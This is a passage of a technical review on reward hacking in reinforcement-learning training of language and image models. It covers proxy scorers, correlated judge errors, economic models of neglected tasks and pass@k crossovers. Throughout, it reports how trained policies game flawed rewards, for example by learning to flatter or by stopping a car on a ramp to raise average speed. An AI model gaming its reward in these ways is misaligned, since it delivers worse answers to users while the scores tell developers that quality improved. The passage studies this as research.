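In the remaining 136 transitions, at least one of the scores didn't change. If the reward and the rating had moved independently, the table's totals would imply about 34 transitions in the top right cell. The 37 observed are therefore weak evidence that training traded quality for reward. The table supports the weaker conclusion that a higher reward on a prompt did not indicate a better answer.

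The study has other limits, most of which Abahana acknowledges. It uses few prompts, one rating per answer from each judge, and stored results rather than repeated training runs. When Abahana counted only changes of more than 0.2 points, the number of reward-hacking transitions across all settings fell from 127 to 86.

### Image models

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for all three gaps and includes scores from before training. The study used GRPO to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator. In one run, the reward was how accurately the image showed the text requested in the prompt, such as a word on a storefront. In the other, it was the score on GenEval, which tests whether an image contains the right objects in the right number, colours and positions. Both tasks had test prompts separate from the training prompts.

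| Measure | Before training | After training on text | After training on GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text accuracy | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| GenEval | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.07 | 4.67 | 4.80 |
| HPSv3, a model of human preferences | 9.70 | 8.11 | 6.73 |
| Diversity of images | 21.84 | 18.15 | 15.6 |

Here training left the model worse than it started on qualities the rewards didn't measure. The text reward scored only the lettering, and the pictures became noisy, with blurred backgrounds. All five outside quality scores fell after training on text, and four of the five fell after training on GenEval. Training on text also lowered the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.52. This is consistent with the difference in prompts, since a request for a shop sign rarely tests whether the model can draw four cups to the left of a plate. Diversity fell in both runs, and neither reward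 measured it.

Training did not harm every capability outside the reward. Text accuracy, for example, rose slightly after training on GenEval. In the text run, a small KL penalty prevented most of the harm. With the penalty, all five quality scores ended above their starting values and diversity fell only to 21.32, but text accuracy reached 0.86, compared with 0.92 in the comparable run without it.

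A team that plotted only the test-set reward would think these runs were healthy, but anyone who opened a few of the images could have seen the problem.

### Whether a second scorer would help

All of these studies detected the decline with another measurement, so an obvious remedy is to rate held-out responses with a second, independent scorer. This works when the second scorer measures the quality in question and doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

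We can treat a score as the true quality of a response plus an error. Suppose training makes responses more flattering, which lowers their quality by 0.10 but raises the first scorer's error by 0.15. Its score rises by 0.05. If flattery raises the second scorer's error by only 0.02, the second score falls by 0.08, and the developers can see that something is wrong. But if both scorers learned from the same labelers, who favored flattery, the second scorer's error might rise by 0.13. Its score would then rise by 0.03 and appear to confirm that quality improved.

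The errors did differ in an experiment by He and colleagues. They compared each image's rank within its batch under the training reward with its rank under two other reward models. They applied the KL penalty only to the images that ranked furthest above their other rankings under the training reward, about 10% of the batch. They also updated the reference model during training. Text accuracy reached 0.91, and HPSv3, which was not used to choose the images, ended at 9.22. Without any penalty, HPSv3 had fallen to 8.11 in one run and 8.32 in another. A program that reads text has little in common with a model trained on people's taste in pictures, so it is not surprising that they ranked bad images differently.

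Reward models for text often share errors. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) examined several reward models for summaries. When one model scored a summary highest in a set, other models from the same pretraining run also overestimated that summary's quality. Models from different pretraining runs agreed with one another less. Combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it.

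General-purpose language models are also far from independent as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine of them on 1,000 items with known answers. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never bring the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a panel of ten open-weight judges was worth 3.51 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style and training seed didn't remove the shared errors.

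By this reasoning, the three judges' agreement about the counselling run is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be. It is still some evidence, because the judges' assessments showed a decline while the reward model's scores showed an improvement. If the judges had shared all of the reward model's errors, their assessments would have shown an improvement too.

Disagreement between scorers can also be a false alarm when it comes from changes too small to be meaningful. In Abahana's study, the two judges' average ratings moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 checkpoint transitions. Ignoring changes of 0.1 points or less leaves only one of those 14 disagreements.

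Even an error-free scorer would address only the first of the gaps if it rated the same held-out responses one at a time. It would score each of the ten poems correctly, but the policy that always writes the best one would still get the highest average score. It would also have no answers about medieval bishops to rate, because the algebra prompts never produce any. To detect those losses, developers have to compare several responses to the same prompt and add prompts from outside the training distribution.

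## Why optimisation can reduce what the reward omits

Gaps in the metrics explain why developers overlook a loss, but not why it occurs. A model could get better at algebra and keep everything else it knew. The usual argument for expecting a loss comes from economics. If rewarded and unrewarded qualities both need the same limited resource, raising one leaves less of that resource for the other.

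### Teachers and piece rates

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills. Similarly, a factory worker paid per item may produce more items of lower quality, or take less care of the machines.

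In the main version of their model, the worker divides time between activities, and the burden of working depends only on the total time worked. Workers enjoy their jobs up to a point, so they work some hours even on a fixed wage and are willing to divide those hours as the employer asks.

Suppose the cost to a worker of working T hours a week is (T − 40)²/2, which is lowest at 40 hours. On a fixed wage, the worker does 20 hours of measured work and 20 of unmeasured work. The employer then adds a bonus of 2 for each measured hour. Switching an hour from unmeasured to measured work now earns the worker 2 at no extra cost, so unmeasured work drops to zero. The worker also adds hours until one more would cost as much as the bonus, which happens at 42 hours. A bonus of 0.1 would also end the unmeasured work, and the worker would do 40.1 hours of measured work.

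This is a real decline because the comparison is with a fixed wage, and in the employer's records measured work more than doubles. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that if the unmeasured activity is essential, the best contract may contain no bonus, even when the employer can measure the other activity well. The extreme result depends on hours being perfectly interchangeable, and their general model also covers jobs in which one activity makes another easier.

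### Four attributes and one limit

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) replaces the limit on the worker's time with a limit on which states of the world are possible. A state s has L attributes that a person values, and the person's utility U(s) rises with each of them. A robot changes the state step by step to increase a proxy utility that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L. A state is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, and C also rises with every attribute, so once the robot reaches C(s) = 0, it can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute i also has a lower bound, bᵢ.

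Their first theorem is that if a robot optimises its proxy completely and settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lower bound in that state. If one of these attributes were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the room this creates to raise a rewarded attribute, and get a higher proxy utility, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose every lower bound is 0 and the system starts with high diversity and well-being:

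| Revenue, engagement, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Sum of omitted attributes | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 2 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

Utility rises at first because the early exchanges gain more than they lose. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the limit, while lowering diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13. At (5, 5, 5, 5) a small exchange gains as much as it loses, and beyond that point further exchanges reduce utility.

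Diversity and well-being fall below their starting levels immediately, but total utility falls below its own only after (7, 7, 1, 1). Between the last two rows, the proxy gains about 1% while the omitted attributes fall to zero. In this example, the losses continue even after the reward curve has almost levelled off.

The first theorem alone doesn't prove that optimisation does harm overall. If diversity and well-being couldn't fall below 4, the final state would be about (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4), with a utility of 19.7, well above the initial 16.

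The second theorem gives two conditions under which the harm has no limit. First, for any utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a sufficiently low bound. Complete optimisation then leaves utility no higher than u, however low u is.

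For example, suppose two attributes x and y must satisfy eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2, utility is x + y, and both start at 0. A robot that maximises x can raise it to at most about 0.69, however far y falls. If y can fall only to −0.5, utility ends at about −0.17. If y can fall to −10, utility ends at about −9.3.

Test accuracy can't fall below zero, so the second theorem doesn't show that forgetting facts could be infinitely harmful. Both theorems also assume complete optimisation, but developers stop training after a certain number of steps.

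### Less than ideal or less than before

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument to AI. In their preprint, an AI agent divides a fixed budget of effort among N qualities, of which an evaluation covers only K. Each quality depends on the effort that goes into it, with diminishing returns. The developers give quality i a weight of wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each quality it covers a weight of rᵢ. The agent behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum with these effective weights:

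- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a quality that it omits

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives behaviour in place of the developers' own aims. The distortion index, Dᵢ, is the effective weight divided by wᵢ. It equals 1 − λ for every omitted quality and is higher for every covered one. Wang and Huang state in Proposition 1 that the agent never puts more effort into an omitted quality than the developers' ideal allocation would, and puts in less if the agent's allocation and the ideal one both give every quality some effort.

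Suppose an agent divides 100 units of effort between two equally valuable qualities, each equal to the square root of the effort it receives. The ideal division is 50–50. If the evaluation covers only one quality, with a weight of 0.8, and λ is 0.5, the effective weights are 0.9 and 0.5. The agent then puts about 76 units into the covered quality and 24 into the omitted one. Total quality is 13.6, compared with 14.1 under the ideal division.

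Proposition 1 proves that the omitted quality gets too little effort, but not that it declined. If the model split its effort 50–50 before training, effort on the omitted quality fell from 50 units to 24. But if the untrained model wasted most of its effort and put only 10 useful units into each quality, training improved both, even though the omitted quality still falls short of the ideal. Silent reward hacking requires a fall below the starting level, so the proposition can't establish it.

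The same example contradicts the preprint's corollary that a covered quality gets less than its ideal effort whenever its index is below 1. Both indices are below 1 here (0.9 and 0.5), but the agent spends the whole budget, so the two qualities can't both get less than their ideal share. The correct threshold is the value of an extra unit of budget to the agent divided by its value under the ideal allocation, which is about 0.73 in this example. The ranking of the indices is still informative when the qualities have similar values and costs.

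Training may not improve a quality even when the reward includes it. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes runs that combine several rewards in a fixed weighted sum. Training can then favour whichever qualities are easier to improve or earn reward more often, even when every reward in the sum is meaningful.

### Do capabilities compete?

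A language model has no working hours to divide, so these arguments apply to it only if something else is scarce, possibly response length. If a model has 300 words for an answer, a longer derivation leaves less room for caveats and examples. The limit matters only when the model reaches it, so a model that normally writes 150 words can add a caveat without cutting anything.

The probabilities of all responses to a prompt sum to one, so making some responses more likely makes others less likely. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward hacking as a shift of probability towards outputs that score well on the proxy but worse on the true objective. Because one response can have several qualities, making one quality more common need not make another less common.

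Suppose a model gets half its answers right, and training removes the wrong answers without changing the mix of right ones. If 20% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones are brief, the share of brief answers falls from 40% to 20%. If 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones are clear, the share of clear answers rises from 60% to 80%. Training changes both shares even though the reward doesn't measure brevity or clarity.

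The rule behind this example is easy to state for one prompt. The policy that maximises reward with a KL penalty multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. As 1/β increases, the average of any other quality q changes at a rate equal to

Cov(r, q)

the covariance of reward and quality over the current policy's responses. A negative covariance means that optimisation lowers the quality, and a positive one means that it raises it. The sign can change as the policy moves, so a reassuring value at the start is no guarantee for the rest of the run.

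The model also uses the same weights for unrelated prompts, so an update that helps with algebra changes weights that it uses to write poetry. For a small update Δ, the effect on another capability is roughly h · Δ, where h is the gradient, the direction that improves that capability fastest. This product can be positive, negative or close to zero, so training on one skill can improve another, harm it or barely affect it.

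Holmstrom and Milgrom make the same distinction for human work. Activities are substitutes if time on one makes time on the other more costly, and complements if it makes the other less costly. Suppose a teacher's cost is

½t₁² + ½t₂² + ct₁t₂ − k(t₁ + t₂)

where t₁ is time on thinking skills, t₂ is time on basic skills, and k is how much the teacher enjoys the work. One teacher has c = 0.5 and k = 6, so the activities are substitutes. Another has c = −0.5 and k = 2, so they are complements. Both start with 4 hours of each activity. A bonus of 3 per hour for basic skills raises t₂ to 8 for both teachers, but t₁ falls to 2 for one and rises to 6 for the other.

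Wang and Huang acknowledge that an omitted quality can "free-ride" on effort that goes into a related one, but they argue that it will still get too little effort unless the two are perfectly correlated. Even if they are right, the effort it gets this way can be enough to keep it from declining.

Spare capacity also weakens the case for decline. If the recommendation system starts at (3, 3, 3, 3), its squares add up to only 36. The robot can raise revenue and engagement quality to 6.4 each without lowering anything, and utility rises from 12 to 18.8. After that, any further gain in the proxy requires lowering diversity or well-being, but a run may end before reaching that point.

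Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot holds constant every attribute the proxy omits, a suitable proxy rises only when true utility does. A KL penalty is a rough substitute, because it discourages change in general, whether or not the change matters. However, developers usually compute it on responses to the training prompts. If those prompts are all algebra problems, the penalty doesn't directly restrain changes in how the model answers questions about history.

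Whether two capabilities compete depends on the pair and on the training setup. In experiments on image generators by He and colleagues, training on lettering lowered the score for placing objects correctly, while training on object placement slightly improved the lettering.

### Trade-off and drift

An unrewarded capability can decline in two ways. In an active trade-off, responses that lack the quality earn more reward, so training reduces that quality. The loss of brevity in the example above is a trade-off, because the longer answers are more often right. In drift, the reward does not depend on the quality, but training changes the weights for other reasons and does nothing to preserve it. For example, a model trained only on algebra may get worse at writing poems, even though it gains no reward from writing worse ones.

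Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model allows for both drift and trade-offs. In their worst case, the robot destroys a large amount of an omitted attribute while barely raising a rewarded one, which is closer to drift than to a trade-off. To exclude such waste, they also assume that the robot is efficient, so that whatever it takes from the omitted attributes goes to the rewarded ones. Under that assumption, a proxy built from the attributes with the most to gain raises utility, at least near the starting state. Language model training does not guarantee this efficiency.

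Indifference alone doesn't explain why drift would lower a capability more often than raise it. A likely reason is that earlier training has already improved it. If the weights are near the best values for a capability, h is close to zero, and a step Δ changes the capability by about

−½ΔᵀHΔ

where the matrix H describes how sharply performance falls off in each direction. Most steps then do some harm, and none can do much good. By this approximation, a step that costs 0.5 points costs 2 points at twice the length and 8 at four times the length. A capability that is far from its best could just as easily drift upwards. The size of the changes matters as well as their direction, and there is some evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning.

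Distinguishing drift from a trade-off matters because the remedies differ. Developers can counter drift by adding some poetry prompts to the training mix or penalising changes in how the model writes poems, and they should lose little reward on algebra. If there is a trade-off, they have to accept a lower reward or change the scorer.

A second run with protection against the loss, such as a selective KL penalty, can help show whether the loss was necessary to raise the reward. In He and colleagues' image experiment, this penalty prevented roughly two-thirds of the decline in a separate score for human preference, with almost no loss of lettering accuracy. Most of that decline was therefore not necessary for accurate lettering. A lower reward in the protected run would be harder to interpret, because a penalty may simply slow learning.

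### When a useful proxy turns harmful

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically why over-optimisation occurs. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, giving less weight to later steps. The possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and corners. Average reward is a linear function on this shape, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and the angle between two directions measures how much the rewards disagree. If the angle between the proxy and true rewards is below 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction raises both. When the path reaches a side of the polytope, it must turn and follow that side. The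 new direction may lower the true reward even though the proxy reward is still rising.

A prompt with three possible answers is enough to show this. Suppose the scores are:

| Answer | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Accurate | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 |

The possible policies form a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives one of the three answers. The starting policy gives each answer a third of the time, so its average proxy score is 0.60 and its average true score is 0.47. The angle between the proxy and true rewards is about 47 degrees.

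The steepest path moves probability from nonsense to the other two answers until the policy never writes nonsense. At that point it flatters 56% of the time and is accurate 44% of the time. The proxy score has risen to 0.91 and the true score to 0.67. From then on, the policy can gain proxy reward only by replacing accurate answers with flattering ones. At the end, the policy always flatters, its proxy score is 1.0, and its true score is 0.40, lower than at the start.

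Both scores rose while there was still nonsense to eliminate, because both rewards score nonsense poorly. Once it is gone, the remaining choice is between outputs that the two rewards rank differently.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is in small artificial decision problems, such as moving around a grid, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Larger angles between the proxy and true rewards made a fall more likely, as did stronger optimisation. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate for language models. The experiments do show that an imperfect proxy often does no harm, even under strong optimisation.

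The angle between the proxy and true rewards doesn't fully predict the damage from optimising the proxy, because rewards that differ only slightly in direction can have very different best policies. In one such case, from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the proxy gives a small reward for an intermediate goal on the way to the final one. Reaching the final goal earns a large reward but commits the agent to a long wait elsewhere. A policy that maximises its average proxy reward therefore stays at the intermediate goal forever.

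Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping training in time. If the angle between the rewards is at most θ, training should stop once the proxy reward gained per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy's reward vector. In the three-answer example, this threshold is 0.55. The gain is 0.75 on the first stretch and 0.14 on the second, so the rule stops training after the first stretch, when the nonsense answer is gone.

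Their experiments confirmed that the rule prevents every decline, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it stops optimisation even when continuing would raise the true score. If flattery really were best, for example, stopping at the turn would leave the true score at 0.91 instead of 1.0. The rule also requires a bound on θ, which is difficult to set for a capability that nobody has thought to measure.

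A KL penalty can limit optimisation in a similar way. Suppose the starting policy gives the same three answers equal probability, for a true score of about 0.47. The policy that maximises the penalised reward has a true score of about 0.60 when the penalty's weight, β, is 0.4. The true score falls to about 0.47 at β = 0.1 and 0.41 at β = 0.05.

### Gradual and sudden losses

In the penalised version of the example, the true score changes smoothly as β falls, because the policy never eliminates an answer completely. Several features of ordinary training also favour a gradual decline within a run. Each update is small, partly because of clipping. If the damage to a capability is proportional to the square of the distance the policy has drifted, the early losses are hard to detect. The model may also lose individual facts at different steps, so its average accuracy across facts declines slowly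 even if it loses each one suddenly. A sharp drop is still possible, but a developer who expects one may overlook a slow decline.

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found abrupt drops in true reward, but between different models rather than between steps in one training run. They built nine flawed proxy rewards for simulated traffic control, COVID-19 policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game. For each one, they trained networks of different sizes, the largest of which had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. Larger networks often earned more proxy reward but less true reward. True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and four of those drops were sudden.

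In one traffic simulation, the true goal was to keep commutes short, but the reward was average speed. When smaller neural networks controlled a self-driving car, it merged onto a busy highway and slowed the other cars slightly. Above a certain size, the networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then moved faster, so average speed rose, but the car on the ramp was stuck and the average commute became longer.

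In the insulin simulation, performance on the true goal worsened without a sudden change in behaviour. The reward was based on lowering medical risk, while the true goal was to lower the patient's total cost. Larger networks reduced the risk by giving more insulin, but the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented.

Optimising a proxy can reduce the true reward even when the two are positively correlated. Pan and colleagues compared proxy and true reward across 30 runs of each policy and found a positive correlation in most of the cases they tested, even for policies that were hacking the reward. A correlation across runs of one policy is weak evidence of how the two rewards will compare under a different policy that a larger network might find.

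The researchers varied training time in only one of their reported tests, on the Atari game. The true reward favoured staying alive and moving smoothly, but the proxy gave too little weight to smoothness. Both rewards rose at first, but the true reward later declined. The same proxy appears to be one of the four that did no harm when the researchers varied network size. A reward that looks safe in one comparison may therefore fail in another, and a short trial on a small model is limited evidence about a long run on a large one.

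## Loss of diversity and creativity

A model can lose variety even if its scorer makes no mistakes. Without a KL penalty, a policy can maximize reward by putting all its probability on one top-scoring response, as Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Diverse Preference Optimization*. This is true even when many responses tie for the top score.

### What a KL penalty preserves

With the penalty, the best policy for a prompt x is

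π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, solve the equation for r and substitute the result into the penalised objective. For one prompt, the objective becomes

β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy has no effect on the first term, and the KL divergence in the second is zero only when π equals π*.

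For two answers a and b to the same prompt, Z cancels and the odds between them are

π*(a) / π*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β )

Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the scorer rates one 0.8 and the other 0.7. The smaller β is, the more this gap matters:

| β | Odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 | 52% |
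| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.02 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |
| 0.01 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

A person might find the two answers about equally good, but at β = 0.02 the policy gives the second one less than 1% of the time.

A mechanical check has a different effect. It gives every correct answer the same score, so the odds between two correct answers don't change. If the reference model solves a problem with algebra 30% of the time, with a diagram 10% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong, the best policy for a very small β uses algebra 75% of the time and a diagram 25% of the time.

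Without the KL penalty, chance can decide which method the model keeps using. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified problem with several equally good options and one bad one. Without the penalty, both GRPO and a simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, end up choosing a single good option, because an option that happens to be sampled more often receives more reinforcement and is then sampled even more. When the penalty is added to REINFORCE, the good options keep their starting proportions. The penalty can preserve variety that the model has at the start of reinforcement learning, but it can't restore variety that earlier training removed.

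### Correct answers that no rollout contains

According to the formula, training should help with problems that the model rarely solves. If the starting model is right 1% of the time, a correct answer earns 1 point more than a wrong one, and β is 0.2, the best policy is right 60% of the time. But a training program has to find the correct answer before it can reinforce it. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points out that if the model is right with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains no correct answer with probability

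(1 − p)^G

With 8 rollouts per group, every rollout fails in 92% of groups when the chance of success is 1% per rollout, and in 98% when it is 0.2%. These groups contribute nothing to the update.

The model's answers to that problem can still change, because updates from other problems alter the same weights. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) found evidence that these changes are for the worse. They trained two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on sets of 7,500 easier and 3,840 harder mathematics problems. They counted how many problems each model solved at least once during training, then drew the same number of answers from its starting version and counted again. The model in training solved more problems at first, but the starting version eventually overtook it.

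This couldn't happen if the policy learned each problem separately, because it would keep answering unsolved problems as the starting model did. Song and colleagues also counted distinct final answers to the problems that were still unsolved, and found that the policy had tried fewer than the starting model. They conclude that as the policy settles on particular answers to the problems it can solve, it also tries fewer answers on the rest. This comparison is a little inexact because the counts for the policy and the starting model may cover somewhat different sets of unsolved problems, but the total number of solved problems doesn't have this weakness.

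### Pass@k and the crossover

Researchers usually measure this kind of loss with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, it is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. On held-out prompts it equals held-out reward, provided that a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.

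Suppose a test has ten problems, and the starting model solves each with probability 0.3. After training, the model solves six of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other four.

| Answers per problem (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.60 |

The curves cross between k = 2 and k = 3. The trained model is better for someone who asks each question once, but much worse for someone who draws 16 answers and uses a program to find a correct one. Held-out reward rose from 0.30 to 0.54 and did not reflect this loss.

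Yue and colleagues began the current debate in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Across several algorithms, model families and tasks, the trained models solved more problems when each model had one answer per problem, but the starting models solved more when each had hundreds. On two mathematics benchmarks, with up to 1,024 answers per problem, the trained model alone solved no more than 1% of the problems. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at producing solutions it could already produce, without adding new ones.

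Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics and sampled 256 answers to each test problem. The results for the trained models are averages over three runs, and the last column shows a variant of GRPO that protects rarely solved problems.

| Answers per problem | Starting model | GRPO | GRPO with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% | 29.0% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% | 58.0% |
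| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% | 67.9% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% | 73.0% |

The loss at k = 256 is only 0.8 percentage points, about as large as the variation between runs, so it is weak evidence of a net decline. On an easier test, the trained model was still slightly ahead at 256 answers. A comparison of two checkpoints from ordinary GRPO is more suggestive. Pass@1 was 25.0% at both step 300 and step 1,000, but pass@256 fell from 70.2% to 68.4%. A developer tracking only pass@1 would have seen no change. Zhou made this comparison only once, so the drop could still be noise.

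According to Zhou, the damage is in problems that the starting model solves between about 0.2% and 10% of the time, where pass@256 fell by 39 points. The size of this effect is uncertain because Zhou reports 654 lost problems of this type but only 201 overall.

### The claim that every gain has a price

In *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, Liu (2026) argues that the crossover is a consequence of higher accuracy. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) In Liu's mathematical model, a policy uses the same mixture of a fixed set of strategies on every problem. Suppose one strategy always solves six of ten problems, and another always solves the remaining four. A policy that uses each strategy half the time has a pass@1 of 0.50 and will almost certainly solve every problem in 16 tries. A policy that always uses the first strategy has a pass@1 of 0.60 but can never solve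 the last four.

Liu proves that if each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can, any change in the mixture of strategies that raises pass@1 also lowers success on at least one problem. To guarantee a crossover, Liu also has to assume that the hardest problems depend entirely on strategies with below-average success.

Neither assumption has to hold. In one of Liu's own counterexamples, three strategies have these success rates:

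| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 100% | 90% | 96% |
| Problem 2 | 90% | 100% | 96% |
| Problem 3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each strategy is the best for some problem. A policy that uses A 60% of the time and B 40% solves the three problems 96%, 94% and 50% of the time. Switching entirely to C gives 96%, 96% and 100%, so the solve rate doesn't fall on any problem.

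The model also holds each strategy's success rate fixed. In it, training can change how often the policy uses a strategy but can't make the policy better at it or teach it a new one, so the theorem leaves open whether real training widens the range of problems a model can solve. Liu trained no language model, and the paper's published example uses Zhou's results, so it isn't independent evidence. The run with protection beat the starting model at every k that Zhou reports. Liu contends that it would still fall behind the starting model beyond 256 answers, which the data can't confirm or rule out.

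### Token limits and statistical noise

Some published crossovers are less certain than they look. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Chen Yang (2026) notes that estimates for neighbouring values of k reuse the same sampled answers, so separate error bars at each k can't establish that two curves cross. Chen Yang instead compared trained and starting models problem by problem, and required statistical evidence both that the trained model led at a smaller k and that it trailed at a larger one. The comparison covered nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had analysed, with limits of about 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per response. Only one model met this standard, narrowly, and it no longer did after a correction for testing several models.

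Failing to meet the standard is weak evidence that no crossover exists. In a simulation based on one of these comparisons, with 1,000 problems and 256 answers to each, the test detected a real crossover only 14% of the time.

The token limit matters because a response that reaches it before giving an answer counts as wrong. Chen Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B, a model trained on mathematics, on the same 1,000 problems with three different limits:

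| Token limit | Starting model's responses that hit the limit | Trained model's responses that hit the limit | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | Visible, but could be noise |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | Statistically supported |

Here the short limit hid the crossover by putting the starting model at a disadvantage. A short limit can also exaggerate a loss. On coding problems with a limit of 2,000 tokens, the trained models hit the limit more often than the starting model and did worse than it at every k up to 64. With 8,000 tokens, neither trained model showed a statistically supported loss.

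For a cleaner test, Chen Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems that didn't overlap with DeepScaleR's training set, allowed about 32,000 tokens and drew 128 answers per problem from each model.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 (points) | Change in pass@128 (points) | Supported crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
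| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

The losses are real for the two smaller models, but they are much smaller than the gains in accuracy. A crossover isn't inevitable, at least up to 128 answers, since the larger models don't have one.

ProRL tests another objection, that crossovers appear because developers stop training too early. The 2025 paper reported that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the set of problems a model can solve. On these competition problems, however, ProRL-1.5B fell behind its starting model at large k. This is evidence against prolonged training as a general cure, although longer training could still help a model solve more problems in other kinds of task.

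Chen Yang also examined which problems the smaller models lost. The starting model solved each of two problems from the AIME competition 14 times in 128 tries. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On average, training helped with hard problems. The deficit at large k came from the 2% to 3% of previously solvable problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. Even when Chen Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of the starting model's correct reasoning, the trained model failed to solve most of these problems. This suggests that the loss involves more than a change in the model's default answer.

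In a controlled experiment, Chen Yang trained one 1.5-billion-parameter model with four versions of GRPO, including one with a weak KL penalty. On 3,000 new problems, all four fell behind the starting model at around k = 200 and stayed behind up to k = 4,096. A version that learned from example solutions, with no reinforcement learning, stayed ahead throughout.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Shan Yang, 2026) compared 20 public models with their starting models on physics and mathematics, using 8 answers per problem. It divided each change in accuracy (pass@1) into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model couldn't. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing accounted for 82% of the change. When the starting model already had enough tokens to finish, most of the gain came from being right more often.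 Newly solved problems, minus those that only the starting model solved, added at most 2.1 points on any test.

These results are consistent with Yue and colleagues' conclusion that reinforcement learning rarely extends a model's reach, but they aren't evidence that training shrinks that reach. The net change in reach on physics averaged +0.3 points across the 20 models. Eight answers are also too few to detect rare abilities reliably, since a model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 85% chance of failing all eight tries.

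### Where in training variety disappears

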